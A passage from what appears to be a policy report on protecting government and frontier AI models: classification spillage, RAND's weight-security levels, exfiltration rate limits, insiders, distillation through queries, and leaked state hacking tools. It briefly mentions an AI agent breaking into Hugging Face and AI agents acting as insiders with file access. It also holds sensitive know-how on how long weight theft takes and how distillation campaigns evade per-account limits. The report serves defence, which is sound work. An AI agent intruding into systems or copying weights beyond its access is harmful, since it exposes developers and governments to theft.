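Moving a model between two compartments at the same classification level causes the same problem. So does sending another agency only the change in the weights, as the weapons laboratories do with each other. Sandia Lab News reports that the laboratories' executives signed a memorandum of understanding on how to handle data and transfer weights. Three laboratories with the same parent agency and similar missions can therefore make this work, but agencies that don't already share secrets would find it much harder.

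Incorrect classification markings make the problem worse. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a memo in which Pentagon officials complain of "incorrect classifications". Suppose that one document in 10,000 is marked Secret but should be Top Secret. A training set of a million documents would then contain about 100 such documents, and any model trained on it would be a spillage from the start. The agency would have to withdraw the model and train a replacement, and other agencies would have to do the same with every model they had built from it.

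The pilot Lawrence describes would use AI to help classify information, starting on a small scale within six months of October 2026. Better markings would make both retrieval and training safer. But Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that software can also make mistakes faster than people. Wallin also raised the aggregate effect, in which an adversary works out a secret by combining many individually declassified pieces of information.

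NSPM-11's definition of AI incident response includes recovery from "data loss or spillage of AI systems". However, none of its published orders uses the term, and it does not explain how officials should classify a trained model or who may approve the model's transfer.

### The case for speed and its critics

In the memorandum, the White House argues that earlier rules slowed the military's use of AI and left it dependent on single suppliers while competitors advanced. An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), adds that demand for AI within the agencies is surging. This argument supports exchanges between enclaves, without which two agencies may pay to build the same tool, or a warning may stay on a network that the people in danger can't reach. Wallin agrees that excessive classification keeps useful information from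 people who need it, including allies, and thinks most information is not sensitive enough for a wrong marking to matter much.

Officials also feel the delay. One told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official was complaining about missing features, such as the ability to build agents or connect the AI to an inbox, which an agency could add without training a model on classified data.

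Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting adoption first. The previous memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, listed others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes the new one for having no such framework. EPIC is a privacy group concerned with civil liberties rather than with secrets reaching analysts who shouldn't see them, but the two concerns overlap when the protected information is about Americans.

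Others think the memorandum departs less from earlier policy. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. He adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in the policy but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out responsibly.

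Nguyen's reading fits most of the text, which also orders standard testing methods and baseline security practices for AI, but it fits the timetable less well. Officials had 120 days both to start the exchanges and to submit those methods and practices for review before publication. Agencies could therefore meet every deadline and still begin exchanging models before they had agreed on rules for securing them.

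## Theft of weights, insiders and copying through queries

Even if an agency keeps a model in the right enclave, others can still obtain its capabilities. A foreign intelligence service could break in and copy the weights, or persuade an employee to copy them. A customer could also collect the model's answers and train another model on them without access to the weights. The locks, guards and encryption that protect the weights do not prevent this kind of copying, so the owner needs separate defences against it.

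### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the scale that most later work on stolen models uses. The report focuses on weights because they combine the results of all the data, computing power and research that went into a model. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to gain access to weights, including stolen passwords, tampered equipment, bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used most of these methods against real systems.

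Weights are in some ways easier to guard than other secrets. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and their size makes them harder to smuggle out unnoticed.

RAND defines each level by the attackers that a system can probably stop. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Main measures added |
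|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by several people |
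| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. RAND's higher security levels (SLs) also need independent layers of security, so that a single unknown flaw doesn't expose the weights. RAND suggests two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

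SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort attackers put into the operations each level is meant to stop. The top cyber powers can each run SL4-level operations more than 100 times a year, but they run only a handful at the SL5 level.

The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because states rarely reveal what they have broken into. A claim that a facility has reached SL5 would therefore rest on expert judgement, even if its owners had tested it carefully.

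RAND also leaves each organisation to decide which security level each model needs. A model the government intends to publish needs little protection against copying, but one trained on weapons data may need SL5.

### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. The following year, the Institute for Progress's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, had already started work in March 2025. Its participants include AI companies, data centre operators and chip makers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

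The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It published a first draft of a standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

Their design puts one isolated network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet, and its equipment sits in shielded rooms built to the rules for the most sensitive American intelligence. The outer network contains "weight enclaves", which hold only the weights and the machines and software that need direct access to them. Each enclave must stay within one facility.

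Suppose a researcher wants to try a new way of fine-tuning the model. The researcher writes the code on the outer network, and the organisation tests and digitally signs it before it can run inside the enclave, which sends back a small set of results. The researcher can't open the weights and experiment with them directly. This removes many opportunities for theft, but a correction that now takes two minutes might have to go through testing again.

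The outlook for securing finished models has improved a good deal since 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that SL5 facilities for running models could be built with proven technology. The design uses data diodes, which physically restrict data to one direction. Because the facilities would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted access, RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, not general use. The conclusion rests on engineering analysis rather than a working facility, and RAND wants detailed design and prototyping to begin next.

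Training a new model at SL5 is harder. Some developers spread a training run across several data centres, but the draft standard forbids direct network links between weight enclaves, so staff would have to carry large transfers on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make such training impossible. Their speculative alternative is to exchange updates by drive once a day.

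Suitable chips are also missing. The draft calls for AI chips that protect weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the chip itself. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the computer's main processor for this protection, and commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add such features. In addition, no reliable way exists to check incoming training data for hidden attacks, and the task force hasn't yet chosen limits for outgoing data.

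Government guidance is at an earlier stage. A NIST (2026) workshop in July included talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, the SL5 draft and a government framework for AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), draft federal guidance published that month, covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to separate work. Existing standards for ordinary data centres fit AI poorly. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, common monitoring tools may not handle the volume of data, and operators may hesitate to shut down a suspicious system because leaving AI chips idle is expensive.

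Some developers were far from SL5 in 2025. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a report in which insiders said that AI laboratories struggled with basic security. Companies may have improved since then, but outsiders have few ways to check.

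### Limiting how fast data can leave

One SL4 measure is hardware that limits how much data can leave the secure area each second, so files as large as the weights take longer to steal. Malicious software can't raise the limit, and the limit works even if nobody notices the theft.

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives as roughly the size of the top open models. Dividing 8 trillion by the link's speed in bits per second gives the number of seconds a thief would need to copy them.

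| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

At one gigabit per second, an intruder could copy the model's weights overnight. At 100 kilobits per second, the intruder would have to stay hidden for two and a half years and use the whole link, which would block every legitimate answer. An intruder who used only a tenth of the link to avoid notice would need 25 years, and by then the model would probably be obsolete.

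A small group could work within the strictest limit because text takes up little space. If each user receives 50 tokens a second and each token takes four bytes, a user needs 1,600 bits per second. A link of 100 kilobits per second could serve about 60 people at once, which might be enough for several hundred staff. But a public chatbot answering a million people at once would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief with access to that much capacity could send out the terabyte of weights in under an hour and a half.

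This may explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use. The arithmetic supports the first view for a classified model with a few hundred users and the second for a popular commercial service.

The limit protects small models much less. A model with 8 billion weights, like one that the nuclear weapons laboratories have trained together, normally takes up about 16 gigabytes, which a thief could send out in 15 days at 100 kilobits per second. Developers often compress models by storing each weight with fewer digits, which can shrink a model to a quarter of its size with a modest loss of quality. The terabyte would then take under eight months to send and the small model less than four days.

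Government projects often adapt existing models, which creates a further problem. An agency might download an open-weight model and train a small file of add-on weights on its own data. An add-on of 35 megabytes, the size mentioned earlier for GPT-3, would take 47 minutes to send, and the thief could download the rest of the model legally. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that their limit depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they call for other controls where it isn't.

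A limit on the network also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a copy. One terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so SL5 facilities would ban personal devices and never leave anyone alone with the equipment. The draft standard also has staff carry large files between sites on drives, which creates a new risk that a drive is lost or stolen. Encryption makes the drive useless to a thief without the key, so the owner has to send and store the keys separately.

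### Insiders

RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant danger. An employee with access to the weights doesn't need to break in, and an outsider who steals that employee's login looks like the employee. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as possible insiders, since agents may have access to the same files as staff and can act on their own.

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues that most work at an AI company doesn't require anyone to read the full weights (Tschirhart and Stockton, *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025). A safety tester can question the model through a chat window, and an engineer trying to speed it up can submit code and receive timings. Only the few people who move or repair the weight files may need to read them. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut this group to a few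 dozen at most, but others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical.

Two-person approval protects against theft by someone who still has access to the weights. The National Security Agency (NSA) began requiring two people to sign off on high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied a large number of its secret files in 2013. For model weights, the system can split an encryption key between two people so that neither part works alone. An engineer who wants to copy the weights to another machine then needs a colleague to check the request and supply the other part.

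A dishonest engineer would then need to recruit or fool the colleague. This is harder than acting alone, but a busy colleague may approve requests without reading them. Rotating the pairs makes collusion more difficult. The SL5 draft also requires one of the two to come from the most trusted group of staff, and requires two authorised people to be present in the secure rooms at all times.

Monitoring can catch some of what approval misses. Software might alert the security team if an administrator who normally checks error logs starts opening weight files at night. The team must then work out whether this is theft or an urgent repair, and after too many false alarms it would start to ignore the warnings. Staff also lose privacy. Thiergart and colleagues question how much monitoring is feasible under the stricter laws of California and Illinois.

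The task force's vetting plan has five levels. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for government clearances, and the organisation repeats its checks every 13 to 18 months, more often for people with greater access. People at the upper levels also have interviews and must report foreign contacts. A company can use only sources legally open to private employers, and the task force doubts that this is enough to find an agent of a capable foreign state.

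A government AI project can investigate people more thoroughly, although this takes months and sometimes years. The project would also lose some applicants. Tschirhart and Stockton cite an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and many of them might not pass. Monitoring would still be necessary, because people with clearances can leak secrets, as Edward Snowden did.

These controls protect know-how less well than weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identify 44 ways methods can leak, and note that a glimpse of a screen can be enough. They recommend dividing the work so that few people know a complete method. Protection against the most capable states might require isolated buildings and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. Researchers might then unknowingly repeat experiments that had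 already failed for their colleagues, which would slow the project.

### Thefts and intrusions on the public record

None of the confirmed cases from 2025 and 2026 appears to involve stolen weights from a leading closed model. The best-documented cases involve employees accused of taking confidential information. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential documents about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In August 2025 the AI company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that the engineer had taken confidential files before leaving for a rival.

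The files in the Google case were documents describing hardware and the software that manages it, so a limit designed to stop the theft of terabytes of weights would not have stopped someone from copying them.

RAND counted one earlier case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Someone posted Meta's LLaMA online in 2023, when the company was offering it only to approved researchers. In 2024 an employee of an early customer leaked a compressed model from Mistral, a French developer. Both developers had given outsiders copies of the weights, so neither leak required breaking into the developer's own systems.

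Attackers also have new tools, such as the AI agent that broke into Hugging Face. Guo and Tomlinson warn that AI makes attacks cheaper and gives defenders less time before attackers exploit a newly announced flaw.

The absence of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a model would have strong reason to keep quiet, since its rival might change its defences if it learned of the theft. Barnett argues that even a state that deleted every copy of a model might be unable to prove it to others.

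### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation needs only the model's answers. The copy is usually less capable than the original overall, but it may come close in the areas the customer's questions covered. The customer still needs chips and a reasonable model to start from, but avoids much of the research that went into the original.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are the largest campaigns for which there are public figures. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) linked the accusation to growing American concerns about Chinese companies gaining an unfair advantage. Google reported a smaller campaign the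 same month, in which someone used more than 100,000 prompts to try to draw out the reasoning of its Gemini models.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much those companies' models improved. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a keen customer could easily reach, so such copying is hard to spot.

The limit on outgoing data does little to prevent copying through queries. If an average answer contains 1,000 tokens, 16 million answers take up about 64 gigabytes, or 6% of the size of the one-terabyte model. At 100 kilobits per second, sending them out would take about two months, compared with two and a half years for the weights. The answers would also pass through the channel that the owner built for them, so the traffic wouldn't look like theft.

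A model's answers occasionally reveal part of its weights. Researchers showed in 2024 that they could recover one layer of some OpenAI models by asking for unusually detailed information about the probability of each word. Companies can block this by providing less detail. Nevo told Tschirhart and Stockton that there was no known way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. By contrast, cryptographers have had decades to show that someone can use a secret key millions of times without exposing it.

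### Defences against distillation and their cost

A developer can limit how many questions each account may ask, check who its customers are and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. RAND includes per-login limits at SL3. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that AI data centres try to detect distillation, and describe gateways that count each user's tokens and slow down heavy users. Anthropic's figures show the weakness of looking at accounts one by one, because the average account in the campaigns it described would have stayed within a limit of 1,000 questions.

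Stricter limits would catch more distillers but would also affect more honest users. A chemist who wants a model to assess 50,000 candidate battery materials may send the same kind of repetitive, automated questions as a rival building a training set. With a limit of 1,000 questions a day, the chemist's work would take 50 days. Identity checks can shut out people who have a good reason for privacy or lack the right documents.

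Developers can also hide a model's intermediate reasoning and show only the final answer. This denies copiers some of the most useful training material, but it also makes mistakes harder for scientists to find. Companies don't appear to publish figures on how many legitimate customers these defences slow down or block, so outsiders can't tell whether the protection justifies the inconvenience.

A government model is harder to copy through queries if its operator knows every user. If a model had 1,000 cleared users, each would have to ask 16,000 questions to match the Chinese campaigns, and a supervisor could question that volume. On a classified network, a distiller would also have to get the answers off the network. A shared scientific platform is more exposed because it has more outside users and encourages automated research. Even a small number of answers could matter if the model has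 a rare skill, since the distiller would need to copy only that skill.

An agency can reduce what it might lose to copying through queries by limiting its most sensitive model to a few users and offering a less capable version more widely. Most users would then have a weaker tool.

### Company weights on government machines

One organisation may own a model while another guards it. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network and share the model with researchers at the other two nuclear weapons laboratories.

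Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" in such arrangements. The users want to keep their questions and data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator of the computers has to worry about malicious code from either. Los Alamos National Laboratory is both operator and user. OpenAI has to trust laboratory staff with its weights, while the laboratory can't let OpenAI see questions about nuclear weapons.

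Confidential computing could reduce the need for trust. A white paper from Anthropic sets out principles for a system that protects the user's data, the model's weights or both while the model runs. OpenAI could send the laboratory encrypted weights that a chip could unlock only after proving that it was an approved chip running approved software. However, the laboratory keeps the chips in its own building, and current commercial designs don't promise protection against someone who can tamper with the chips. For now, OpenAI depends mainly on the laboratory's guards, clearances and network controls.

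A government laboratory's defenses may well be better than a company's. RAND's measures for SL5 include protection equivalent to that given to Top Secret intelligence with separate access lists, and weapons laboratories have long provided that kind of protection. But every extra copy gives thieves another target, and RAND lists less secure copies as a common weakness. The Mistral leak shows that a developer can lose a model through a customer even when its own buildings are protected.

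Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos appears to have published terms on who would investigate a leak or pay for the damage. The laboratory controls the building and the people, so it is best placed to prevent a leak. OpenAI chooses which model to supply and can limit its losses by withholding its newest one. OpenAI can't watch for misuse on a classified network as it would on its own service, so the laboratory has to do that too.

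Responsibility is harder to assign when a commercial cloud runs on a government network, because an agency, a cloud company and a model developer may each control part of the system. If an intruder used a cloud administrator's account to copy the weights, the developer would suffer most of the commercial loss even though it managed neither the account nor the building. A contract can't recover stolen weights, but it can name one party to lead the response and require the others to report intrusions quickly.

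### Help from the NSA

The NSA created its AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect American AI from foreign attackers. The centre works with companies through the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which gives defence contractors free services such as warnings about malicious websites and checks for exposed systems. It can also share some of what the agency knows about foreign hackers, which a company couldn't learn by itself.

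In April 2024 the centre and agencies from the United States and allied countries published advice on running AI systems securely, which recommended keeping weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network and storing them on protected hardware where feasible. These measures are closer to the middle of RAND's scale than to SL5.

Companies would need more than advice to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues would prefer NSA-certified encryption equipment for links between sites, but only government bodies and their contractors can get it. They also suggest that government involvement could make up for the limits of private vetting. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2025 would have the centre write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states, but companies wouldn't have to follow it.

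## Government hacking tools that others obtained and used

The NSA has lost secrets of the kind it now helps companies protect. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that researchers widely attribute to the agency, and criminals and foreign states used them. No government AI project appears to have reported a comparable loss, so cases involving hacking tools are the best evidence of what happens when others obtain a digital capability built by a state. Most of these tools are exploits, code that uses a software flaw to get into a device.

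### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former agency employees recalled that colleagues marvelled at its power and worried about the damage it could do if it got out, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a Washington Post report. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw, but the agency kept using the tool for more than five years.

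Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's hacking tools. According to Symantec's *Buckeye*, the group began releasing samples in August 2016, offered the rest to the highest bidder, and published a large final batch, including EternalBlue, in April 2017. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue exploits only after the theft, The Next Web reported in *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017). Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, a month before the exploit appeared online.

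On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread, locking files on more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and demanding payment to release them. A security researcher activated a "kill switch" that evening, which stopped the software from locking more machines. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and other trusts in England's health service and infected another 603 organisations, including 595 GP practices. Officials identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the full number was over 19,000. The government later estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million.

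NotPetya followed in June and was the work of Russian military intelligence. It spread from Ukraine through the networks of international companies. The Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) put the losses of just three victims of the officers' malware at nearly $1 billion. Estimates of NotPetya's worldwide cost go as high as $10 billion, according to CyberScoop. EternalBlue doesn't account for all of this damage, because NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to spread to patched machines.

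The NSA's share of the blame is hard to determine. The health service had two months to install the patch, and the National Audit Office concluded that basic precautions would have prevented the infections. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, far fewer machines would still have been vulnerable in 2017.

### The CIA's Vault 7 files

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of CIA documents about tools for hacking phones, computers and televisions. The source was Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had helped build such tools for the agency. A jury convicted him of espionage offences in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered possession of child sexual abuse images.

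An internal CIA review, which Senator Ron Wyden published in part in 2020, estimated that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The unit that built the tools let staff share administrator passwords and had no effective controls on removable drives. The reviewers admitted that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the agency might never have known.

The CIA leak did much less measured harm to outsiders than EternalBlue. The CIA had to abandon tools and operations. Cisco learned from the documents that more than 300 models of its network switches had a serious flaw. WikiLeaks withheld most of the working code, which probably explains much of the difference in harm. But it published the source code of Hive, a system for controlling infected machines, and in 2022 researchers at the Chinese company Qihoo 360 found an adapted version in use.

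### Trenchant's exploits and the Coruna kit

States also buy exploits from contractors. Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the United States and a few allies. In October 2025 its former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker.

The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that the broker signed written contracts promising Williams up to $4 million in cryptocurrency for the tools, with extra payments for continuing support. His employer lost $35 million. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that, according to the US Treasury, the broker, Operation Zero, then sold the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

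A week after the sentencing, Google described Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits for iPhones running software released between 2019 and 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the kit through three users in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had hidden it on Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year, criminals in China were using the whole kit on fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency from any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone.

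The security company iVerify counted at least 42,000 affected devices, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026). In November 2026, iVerify said criminals using Coruna or another kit, DarkSword, accounted for about 75% of the spyware it detected. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that iVerify's free checks found about one infection per 1,000 scans. iVerify sells phone protection, and people who scan their phones may already suspect a problem, so the rate for all iPhones could be lower.

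The evidence about where Coruna came from varies in strength.

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Three different groups used the kit in 2025 | Google collected code from each campaign | Established |
| Its authors also wrote exploits for Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign exposed in 2023 | Kaspersky compared the code | Strong, though from one company |
| Trenchant wrote at least part of it | Two anonymous former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch so | Likely but unconfirmed |
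| It escaped through Williams | The dates fit, and the broker sold to Russian clients | Suspected |

iVerify goes furthest. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) attributes the kit outright to the United States, although the company told CyberScoop only that it had "some evidence" of this. Google calls the route by which it spread "unclear". Kaspersky (2026), a Russian company whose own staff were among Triangulation's targets, names no state. The Russian government has blamed the United States for that campaign, and the NSA declined to comment. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, notes the speculation that Williams sold Coruna to Russia, but the Justice Department has not publicly identified the stolen components as part of the kit.

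### How using a tool discloses it

These tools got out through a thief, an insider or a dealer. Attacks also "essentially teach the victims how to attack", according to Dark Reading's *How a Chinese Nation-State Group Reverse-Engineered NSA Attack Tools*. An exploit has to reach the target's device to work, and a skilled target can capture it there.

Symantec found a probable case involving Buckeye, a Chinese espionage group. In March 2016, Buckeye used a version of a tool that the Shadow Brokers published a year later. It attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, a school or university in Belgium. Buckeye's version differed from the leaked one and seemed newer, and the group never used the management software included in the leak. Symantec therefore thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tool from network traffic captured during an American attack. It considers theft from a badly secured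 server or help from an insider less likely, but has not ruled out either.

Buckeye combined the tool with its own exploit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft didn't patch until March 2019. A state that captures a tool can therefore develop a capability that the tool's inventor never had.

Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian* describes a similar case, in which another Chinese group, APT31, copied an exploit from the same American source in 2014 and used it from at least 2015, including against American targets. Check Point concludes that APT31 had the original files more than two years before the Shadow Brokers leak. The group may have captured them during an attack or taken them from a server, so the evidence that it copied the exploit is stronger than the evidence of how it got the files.

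A target can also report what it finds. In 2023, while monitoring its office Wi-Fi, Kaspersky discovered Operation Triangulation, a series of attacks on the iPhones of dozens of its employees. It found four previously unknown flaws, which Apple then patched. Coruna checks for the version of the iPhone software that contained those fixes, which suggests that its developers studied the discovery and kept using their framework after losing some of its exploits.

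An agency can reduce the risk of someone capturing its hacking tool by using the tool rarely, but the total risk grows with each use. If each use carries a 1% chance of capture, the total chance is about 10% after ten uses and 63% after a hundred. Nobody outside the agencies knows the real figures, and some targets are much better at catching intruders than others.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

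An agency that discovers a software flaw can tell the maker or keep it secret and use it for spying. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The process dates from 2010, but the White House published its full charter only in November 2017, after WannaCry.

If an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a popular internet router, the agency submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA also runs, and recommends disclosure or secrecy. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one working day, and they have five working days to agree or object. If they can't settle a dispute, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies votes on it. Its members include the CIA and the Pentagon, but also the Treasury and the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security.

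The board considers how widely people use the router, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw and how much intelligence it would yield. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the manufacturer within seven working days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders at least once a year.

Defenders of the process argue that keeping some flaws secret helps agencies track terrorists and hostile states, and that rivals would not disclose the flaws they have found in return. Critics answer that the same software is used in the United States. Schneier points out in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that EternalBlue was probably discovered after the process began, and that the flaw left critical American systems at risk for years. He also complains that outsiders couldn't tell whether every flaw went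 through the process or whether anyone reviewed old decisions.

The charter addresses the second complaint better than the first. It requires regular review, but it also allows agreements with private companies or foreign partners to restrict what the government may disclose. An exploit bought from a firm such as Trenchant could come with such an agreement. The government also publishes few figures. It reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had previously withheld, but did not say how many it still held.

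Other countries have different policies on disclosing software flaws. In 2018, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own decision process, which favors disclosure by default. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council that these reports reach bodies connected to Chinese state hacking.

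### When AI finds flaws in large numbers

Keeping a flaw secret makes sense only while others are unlikely to find it. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 private exploits and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied reported flaws in products such as Chrome and Android, and found that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The studies covered different kinds of flaws, so their rates are not directly comparable.

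If others find a fraction r of the flaws each year, the share still secret after t years is (1 − r)^t. The last row of the table uses a much higher rate to illustrate the possible effect of widespread AI searching.

| Share found by others each year | Still secret after one year | Still secret after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 75% |
| 15% | 85% | 44% |
| 50% (illustrative) | 50% | 3% |

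At the lowest rate of rediscovery, an agency could reasonably expect a flaw to stay secret for as long as the NSA used EternalBlue, while at the highest, someone else would almost certainly find it in that time. AI probably raises the rate, because many people can now search the same code with similar models. A government with far better models than anyone else might find flaws that others would miss, but agencies mostly seem to use the same commercial models as their rivals.

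The volume would also be a problem for the VEP, because officials from ten agencies can debate a few dozen flaws a year but not thousands. They would need a default rule for most cases, and the numbers in the table support disclosure as the default.

After a flaw is disclosed, someone still has to confirm that it is real, write a patch and persuade people to install it. Many open-source projects rely on a handful of volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data on billions of devices, ended their cash rewards for bug reports in January 2026 after false reports, many written with AI, took up too much of their time.

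### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up three arrangements relevant to leaks.

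The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that chose to join. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm those it finds, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. This addresses the problem curl's maintainers faced, because a volunteer could receive one confirmed report instead of 50 doubtful ones. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* notes that the plan resembles an information-sharing centre the administration had already proposed.

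The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA uses that process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also lets the government share its assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate.

Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Officials and the developer choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. The government may therefore see a model more than 30 days before the public does. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

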